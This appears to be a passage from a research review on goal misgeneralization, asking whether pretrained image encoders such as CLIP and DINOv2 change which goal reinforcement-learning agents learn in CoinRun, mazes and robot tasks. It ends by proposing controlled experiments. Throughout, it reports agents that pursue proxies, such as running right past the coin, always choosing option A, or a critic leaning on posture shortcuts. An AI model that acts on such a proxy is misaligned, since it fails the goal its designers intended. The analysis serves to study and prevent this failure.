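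Since CLIP connects pictures with words, the researchers next tried to pass its meanings on to the language model. They took 5,285 tokens that both models know. With CLIP's representations of these tokens as the rows of *F* and the language model's as the rows of *E*, they looked for the table *W* that best turns one into the other:

$$\min_W \lVert FW-E\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W^{\top}W=I$$

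The condition on *W* lets it rotate or reflect CLIP's representations but not stretch them. The mapping worked reasonably well on photographs. For a picture of a polar bear, the closest tokens included "polar", "bear" and "ice".

On the Memory task, six other Minigrid tasks and eight tasks in a simple 3D world, Paischer and colleagues found no significant difference among HELMv2, the version with the meaningful rotation, and a version with a random rotation. A rotation leaves the distances between images unchanged, so the language model could distinguish the key from the ball equally well either way. CLIP seems to have helped by making the images distinct, rather than through what it had learned about their content. An encoder trained on ImageNet without any captions did best on the Memory task.

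CLIP may not have linked the images to the right words. Its closest tokens for the simple drawings in the Memory task included "miner", "narrow" and "pixel". Others hinted only slightly at the right object, such as "sword" for the key and "pong" for the ball. Paischer and colleagues expect meanings to help more in realistic scenes. The result suggests that in cartoon games like CoinRun, a CLIP encoder could make a coin easy to distinguish from a saw without firmly connecting the coin to the word "coin".

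### When the robot's own state is enough

A more recent study comes closer to changing only the encoder. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on 18 tasks, starting its image encoder from random weights, from DINOv2, or from training on demonstrations of the task. They kept the learning algorithm the same within each comparison.

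Whether a pretrained encoder helps can depend on the algorithm that trains the rest of the agent. With an algorithm called EXPO, encoders from DINOv2 or from imitating the demonstrations did about as well as random ones or worse. With PPO, run on three of the tasks, every pretrained encoder raised the average success rate, from 86.4% with random weights to 90.6% with DINOv2 and 94.0% with the imitation encoder. Nearly all of this gain came from one task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, where results from random weights varied widely between seeds.

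We can't tell from these success rates which of two goals an agent learned. The test episodes were new, but the objects' positions varied in the same way as in training. Each of the 15 tasks from RLBench, one of the two task collections, also had the same goal in every episode. In one task, the arm always had to open the bottom drawer, so it never needed to find out which drawer someone wanted.

Hung and colleagues also found a reason why a good encoder may not help. Besides the images, the critic receives the robot's *proprioception*, information about its own posture, such as the position of its gripper. In successful demonstrations, the arm's posture alone shows roughly how far the task has progressed. A critic trained on these demonstrations can therefore predict future reward while making little use of the images. Hung and colleagues call this the *proprioception shortcut*.

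They measured it by swapping inputs between moments in the demonstrations of the nut task. They paired each moment with another chosen at random and noted the gap *D* between the critic's two estimates (the second minus the first). They then replaced one input at the first moment, either the posture or the image, with the one from the second, and noted *M*, the distance that the first estimate moved. Over all pairs, the critic's reliance on that input is

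$$\text{reliance}=\frac{\sum M D}{\sum D^2}$$

Suppose the estimates at the two moments are 0.4 and 0.9, and swapping only the posture moves the first estimate to 0.85. That covers 90% of the gap, so the result for this pair alone would be 0.9. A result of 0 would mean that the input has no effect on the critic's estimate.

| How the critic was trained | Reliance on posture | Reliance on image |
|---|---|---|
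| SAC, a standard algorithm | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| SAC with an added imitation term | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| EXPO, on demonstrations only | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| VRP, Hung and colleagues' method | 0.35 | 0.53 |

VRP adds a second training task that trains the critic to give higher values to actions like the demonstrator's than to other actions at the same moment. The arm's posture doesn't show where the nut is, so the critic needs the image to distinguish good moves from bad ones. When EXPO started from encoders trained this way, its average success rate over all 18 tasks rose from 81.0% to 91.7%, and the agents needed about half as many steps.

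The critic could predict the reward from the posture alone, so it had little to gain from the image, much as InstructRL had little to gain from its unchanging instruction. A pretrained encoder can't fix this by representing the scene better. DINOv2's features contained more information than random ones about the nut's angle relative to the gripper, but using them with EXPO brought little or no improvement.

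A critic can ignore the image without having learned a wrong goal. Hung and colleagues measured this shortcut only in demonstrations, all of which succeeded, and in those the critic's estimates tracked real progress towards fitting the nut on the peg.

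## Better perception or a different goal?

The experiments that distinguish between two goals also changed a lot besides the pretrained model, and those that varied almost nothing but the encoder used tests with only one goal. The table lists the main cases.

| Experiment | How it used the pretrained model | What else differed | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructRL, from Kim and colleagues | Frozen M3AE encoded the images and the instruction | No matching agent from scratch; older agents differed in training method, data, image size and instructions | Reaching the intended target |
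| ARP, also from Kim and colleagues | CLIP scored progress in training and in the test | Compared with InstructRL, an extra input and a second training task | Reaching the intended target |
| GPT-4 feedback in the corner maze, from Nait El Barj and Sautory | GPT-4 compared runs between two stages of training | A new reward, based on mazes with the cheese anywhere | Reward with the cheese anywhere |
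| Option-A training, from Mishra and colleagues | The pretrained model was the whole agent | Every model was pretrained; the position of the right answer varied | Right answers, and how often the model chose A |
| DreamerV3 with new encoders, from Jones and colleagues | DINOv2 or CLIP encoded the images | The encoder's size, design and image resolution | Reward after changes to the scene |
| Robot arm trained with PPO, from Hung and colleagues | DINOv2 or another pretrained network encoded the images | For DINOv2, the encoder's design | Success at the trained task |

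Only the option-A researchers counted how often an agent followed the proxy. In the other cases, a higher score could mean that the agent had learned a different goal, or only that it saw better, survived longer or had extra help.

### What goes into a coin rate

On any displaced-coin level, an agent either seeks the coin or does something else, usually running right. An agent that seeks the coin may die on the way, and one that doesn't may run into it anyway. Adding the two ways of getting the coin gives

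$$P(\text{coin})=P(\text{seeks})\,P(\text{success if seeking})+P(\text{does not seek})\,P(\text{incidental pickup})$$

or, in short, $C=qs+(1-q)k$.

A better encoder can raise an agent's coin rate without making it seek the coin more often. Suppose an agent seeks the coin on 10% of levels and succeeds on 90% of those. On the other levels, it picks up the coin by accident 55% of the time, about as often as the random right-mover did. Its coin rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.55, or 58.5%. Now suppose a better encoder helps it dodge saws and travel further, so that it picks up the coin by accident on 65% of the other levels. Its coin rate becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.65, or 67.5%, a gain of nine points.

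A change of goal could produce the same gain if the agent sought the coin on about 36% of levels and incidental pickup stayed at 55%. Here, each extra point of incidental pickup raises the coin rate by 0.9 points, while each extra point of coin-seeking raises it by only 0.35, because an agent that ignores coins already gets more than half of them.

It helps to count where the agent ends up when it misses the coin. Suppose that, on levels where it doesn't seek the coin, the original agent reaches the wall 25% of the time and dies or gets stuck 20% of the time. Suppose these figures are 30% and 5% for the agent that survives better.

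| Agent | Coin | Wall | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 22.5% | 19.0% |
| Survives better, same goal | 67.5% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Seeks the coin more often, same survival | 67.5% | 16.1% | 16.4% |

The better survivor reaches the wall more often than before, and the agent with the changed goal reaches it less often.

Researchers could also estimate *q* directly. The rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin, which Langosco and colleagues used as a baseline, gives *k*, and an agent with the same encoder trained on randomly placed coins gives a rough value for *s*. Then

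$$q=\frac{C-k}{s-k}$$

For the better survivor, this is (0.675 − 0.65)/(0.9 − 0.65), which gives the correct answer of 10%. The estimate assumes the agent is equally likely to seek the coin on every level. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close. A CoinRun agent with that habit would mostly seek coins it would have reached anyway, so the estimate would be too low.

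### Other differences that affect the score

Of these differences, recognising the coin in new places is the hardest to separate from a change of goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. If the agent would approach any coin it recognised, a better encoder would raise *q* by improving its perception, but better recognition alone wouldn't help an agent that had learned to run right. The maze agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* received the cheese's position on a separate grid and still went to the corner, so poor perception doesn't explain their behaviour.

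Instructions can also raise *q* without changing what the agent has learned to do by itself. ARP, for example, may go to the coin only while CLIP's score guides it there. To separate the encoder's effect from the instruction's, researchers would have to run the same encoder without an instruction, and ideally also with an instruction about the wall.

Training by imitation rather than reinforcement learning probably puts the pretrained agents at a disadvantage in this comparison. Kim and colleagues note that imitators often stop behaving meaningfully in new environments. An agent trained on 500 successful recordings has little experience of recovering from a bad jump, whereas a PPO agent learns from its own mistakes over 200 million steps. This would lower both *s* and *k* for the imitator, and the resulting low coin rate could be mistaken for goal misgeneralization. InstructRL's encoder may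 therefore have provided a benefit that was hidden by the training method.

The form of an encoder's output can matter more than the encoder's size. Jones and colleagues replaced only the image encoder in DreamerV3. The original encoder produces a 4×4 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. DINOv2 produces 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches, and CLIP produces a single list of 768 numbers for the whole image. A policy can easily find a coin in a grid, because the coin's signal appears in a particular cell. CLIP's list keeps the coin's position only if position was useful in pretraining, and the caption "a gold coin" fits a picture wherever the coin is. An agent with this encoder might detect a coin without being able to locate it, and then running right would be its best option whatever its goal.

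Most pretrained encoders learned from photographs, so cartoon graphics add another problem. *SegDAC* (2025), which presents an agent built on the image-segmentation model SAM, describes the trade-offs between ways of training an encoder. Frozen features keep training stable but may not suit the task, while full fine-tuning often makes training less stable and can damage the encoder. An encoder trained from scratch fits the game's graphics but can easily overfit the training environment. Both poor fit and overfitting can therefore affect a comparison between a frozen encoder and one trained from scratch.

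### When the encoder drops the feature that matters

An encoder can also lose the information the reward depends on. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) uses small test worlds in which a patch in the corner of a 12×12 image is either on or off. The agent earns a reward when its action matches the patch. The patch changes at random from step to step, while the rest of the image changes predictably. Pendharkar trained identical encoders with six objectives and tested whether a linear classifier could tell from their output whether the patch was on.

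One objective, called JEPA, trains an encoder to predict its own representation of the next image. This encoder lost the patch, and the classifier was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three variants that also used the agent's actions reached only 52%. An encoder trained to rebuild the whole image kept the patch, along with every irrelevant detail. Adding a reward signal to JEPA also brought the classifier to 100%, and that encoder dropped features that didn't affect reward.

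Pendharkar increased JEPA's capacity from 16 output numbers to 1,024, but the classifier's accuracy rose only from 51% to 56%. Labelling 2% of the steps with reward information raised accuracy to 77%.

CoinRun's coin doesn't move, so this experiment doesn't imply that JEPA would lose it. The encoders in the table weren't trained with JEPA, and M3AE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and text, is closer to the objective that kept everything. But the experiment shows that a rich representation can lack the feature a task needs. If a pretrained agent ignores coins, someone should check whether its encoder has dropped them.

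The remedy would also be weaker in CoinRun. In Pendharkar's worlds, only the patch predicts the reward, but in the standard CoinRun training levels, the wall predicts it just as well as the coin does. An encoder trained to predict reward could therefore keep information about the wall and discard information about the coin.

### Can good features settle an ambiguous reward?

A sceptic can argue that none of these details matter much, because a better encoder adds no evidence about which goal the designers want.

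Training has to produce some policy, and the features affect which one it finds first. Langosco and colleagues allow for this when they say that goal misgeneralization in these games is unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour. A pretrained encoder is one way to change those biases.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a theorem that makes both positions more precise. They consider logistic regression, a simple classifier with weights *w*, inputs *x* and labels *y* that are either 1 or −1. It minimises

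$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right)$$

Suppose the training inputs all lie in a subspace *W*, meaning that some directions never vary in training, and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ converges to

$$\hat w=w^{*}+\operatorname{proj}_{W^{\perp}}w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions the data never covers. Training doesn't change this part because every update is a weighted sum of training inputs, which can't move the weights in those directions.

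A toy version of the coin problem has two inputs, the direction of the coin and the direction of the wall. Each is 1 for right and −1 for left. In training they are always equal, so the data can determine only the sum of their weights. In this example, that sum is 2. The table shows what happens on a test level with the coin on the left and the wall on the right. The agent goes left if the weighted total of the inputs is negative.

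| Starting weights (coin, wall) | Weights after training | Total on the test level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | No preference |
| 1, −1 | 2, 0 | −2 | Goes to the coin |
| −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2 | Goes to the wall |

All three classifiers fit the training data equally well, and only their starting weights determine what they do on the test level. If training includes some levels with the coin and the wall in opposite directions and runs long enough, the data determine both weights, whatever their starting values.

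A frozen encoder works slightly differently, because the policy on top of it starts untrained. The encoder influences the policy through how strongly it represents each feature. Suppose it doubles the coin's signal and leaves the wall's unchanged. A linear policy that starts from zero then learns a coin weight twice as large as its wall weight. Each weight is multiplied by its signal, so the coin has four times the wall's influence and the agent goes to the coin. The same squaring appears in Brown and Young's model of maze agents.

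The sceptic is right that the features add no evidence, but when both goals fit the training data equally well, the features can still determine which one the agent learns. Nothing in the mathematics makes them favour the coin. An encoder could just as well represent a tall wall more strongly than a small coin, and a policy can learn to keep moving right without using any image features.

### Pretraining with and without counterexamples

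Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, made the comparison missing from CoinRun, but with sentences instead of games. They trained BERT from both pretrained and random weights, and also trained larger pretrained models. One task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, pairs that share most of their words usually have this relation, so word overlap is a proxy for it. The HANS test contains pairs whose words overlap but where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The other task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and the PAWS test contains questions with the same words in a different order.

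| Model | Ordinary implication pairs | HANS | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained on more text | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS, and Tu and colleagues traced this to a few counterexamples in the training data. Of the 393,000 training pairs, 727 (about 0.2%) looked like the difficult HANS cases. When they removed pairs that contradicted the proxy, starting with those with the most overlap, accuracy on HANS fell. Once the removals reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, like the model trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. Accuracies are averages over five seeds.

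Pretraining did not clearly improve results on PAWS, even though the training data contained 247 similar counterexamples. The word-order patterns in PAWS are harder to learn than the patterns in HANS. Models that Tu and colleagues trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy, but those trained on PAWS had difficulty reaching 90% with almost 12,000 examples. Counterexamples apparently help only if the model can learn the underlying pattern from the examples available.

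BERT with random initial weights was trained on the same 727 counterexamples and gained nothing from them, so pretraining did change what the model learned from identical data. But the model without pretraining also scored 17 points lower on ordinary sentence pairs, so its failure on HANS may reflect weak language ability rather than a preference for the proxy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues handle this problem better. They train many models from scratch and fit a line that predicts each model's accuracy on the changed test from its ordinary accuracy. A pretrained model's *effective robustness* is how far it scores above that line, so being a better classifier overall does not by itself increase it.

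Cohen-Wang and colleagues then added a coloured tint to ImageNet photographs. In one experiment, the tint matched the photograph's label half the time in training and was random otherwise. In the test, it was always random, and pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness. In other experiments, the test images were upside down or had tints absent from training, and pretrained models did much better than the line predicted. The researchers conclude that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with biases in the training data.

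Cohen-Wang and colleagues found one exception, which fits the findings of Tu and colleagues. Pretrained models had an advantage when the tint matched the label 90% of the time, which made counterexamples rarer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these models generalized better from the few images with random tints.

They also trained models to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full collection was hardly more robust than the models trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on only 64 pictures of women, in which every original was paired with a copy with the opposite hair colour, and the resulting model was both accurate and robust. Models trained from scratch needed many more such pairs to reach similar accuracy. If agents behave similarly, a pretrained CoinRun agent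 might need far fewer displaced coins in training than Langosco and colleagues' agents did.

The two papers seem to contradict each other about extrapolation because they use the word differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say extrapolation is what pretraining helps with, and they mean handling inputs that look new when the intended rule still works, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to classify night-time ones. Tu and colleagues say pretraining doesn't make extrapolation possible, but they mean following a rule that training gave the model no reason to prefer. The displaced-coin test requires both, because the scene is new and the coin is away from the wall for the first time.

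In the GPT-2 experiments by Cruz and colleagues, the model followed the intended feature without any counterexamples when that feature was the easiest to detect. But the models that learned to choose option A followed that proxy even though they could often solve the problems. We can't use these results to calculate an effect for CoinRun. They do suggest that when the intended feature and the proxy fit the training data equally well, pretraining favors the intended feature only if it makes that feature much easier to use than the proxy. In CoinRun, the coin would be at a disadvantage because running right is so easy.

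Pretraining can also introduce new proxies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model that was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of object, none of them tennis balls. It was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, but a model trained from scratch was not.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A decisive experiment would swap only the encoder. Research outside goal misgeneralization offers good precedents. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares 14 frozen image encoders on 21 robot tasks and changes nothing else. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compares two encoder designs in eight Procgen games, with the same algorithm, settings and output layers. In the PPO experiments by Hung and colleagues, only the image encoder starts with pretrained weights.

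For CoinRun, researchers could train agents with four versions of one encoder: pretrained and frozen, pretrained and fine-tuned, random and frozen, and random and trained. The frozen random encoder has the same size, output format and image resolution as the frozen pretrained one, so if both produce the same change in behaviour, pretraining isn't the cause. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer would be an even closer control, because it destroys what the encoder learned but keeps the sizes of the weights.

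The algorithm should be the same for all four, and it matters which part of the algorithm trains the encoder. In EXPO, the other algorithm that Hung and colleagues used, only the critic's loss trains it. Fine-tuning with such an algorithm would shift the features towards whatever predicts reward, which in CoinRun includes the wall.

Researchers should compare agents' goals only once the agents do equally well on new levels with the coin in its usual place. They could save each agent at several stages of training and compare the stages with equal success rates, or fit a line, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. They should also compare agents after equal amounts of training, since two equally skilled agents could have different goals just because one trained for longer. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off after about three passes through the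 data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures competence more finely, by scoring every move against the best possible route. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, on walking to a goal square in grids written out as text. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in 7×7 grids to 78.7% in 15×15 grids. In a maze with two possible goals, researchers could score each move against both the best route to the cheese and the best route to the corner, and low scores on both would show that the agent is not navigating well to either.

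Arghal and colleagues also mirrored, rotated and otherwise rearranged the grids without changing their difficulty, and found no significant change in performance. Mirroring would be a good test in the corner maze, because it moves the cheese to the top left without lengthening the route. It would work less well in CoinRun, where an agent has had little practice running left.

**Separating the coin from the end of the level.** The test levels should put the coin on a side branch that an agent running to the wall never enters. Incidental pickup *k* is then close to zero, and the formula simplifies to $C=qs$. If an agent gets the coin on 45% of these levels and can reach it 90% of the time when it tries, it seeks the coin on half of the levels. The level should end when the agent touches either the coin or the wall, so it can't collect both. Varying the length of the detour would show how far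 an agent will go for a coin.

The levels also need a conspicuous object that gives no reward. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent with a pretrained encoder might likewise approach anything bright, and a gem placed beside the route would show whether it was seeking coins or just bright objects.

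A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to predict what was in each square of the grid. Probes with one hidden layer were right about 70% of the time. In 11×11 grids, their accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for linear probes. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map decoded by the probes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many errors may have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a wrong goal. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square.

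In CoinRun, researchers could use a probe to check whether the encoder represents the coin's position on the levels where the agent runs past it. If the position is missing, the failure is at least partly perceptual. If it is present, a wrong goal becomes a more likely explanation, but the policy may still be unable to use the information the probe can read. Arghal and colleagues found that editing one layer's activity at the positions they had probed did not change the model's moves. They had to edit all layers at once. Researchers would therefore need to alter the coin's representation and see whether the agent changes course, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

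Each encoder needs agents trained with different shares of displaced coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied this share in mazes. The researchers also put the cheese in 122 different places in one maze and mapped the places where the agent earned its reward. A map like this for each encoder would show whether pretraining extends the area in which the agent pursues the cheese or only improves its play near the usual corner.

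| Result when competence is equal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Pretrained agents take more detours for the coin even with no counterexamples | Pretraining can break a perfect tie |
| No difference without counterexamples, but pretrained agents need fewer of them | Pretraining helps agents learn from evidence about the goal |
| Pretrained agents collect more coins along the route but take no more detours | They survive longer or pass closer to coins |
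| The frozen random encoder has the same effect | The network's design matters, not its pretraining |

Maze agents trained identically except for the random seed can end up with different goals, so the number of agents matters more than the number of test levels. Suppose half of the agents trained from scratch seek the coin and 80% of the pretrained ones do. Researchers would need about 40 agents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four encoders at five shares of counterexamples each would then require 800 agents. At the 30 hours per agent that Langosco and colleagues needed, training them would take 24,000 hours on a graphics card. In a small maze like the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek built, where training took about 40 minutes, it would take about 530 hours, although a large pretrained encoder would add to that.
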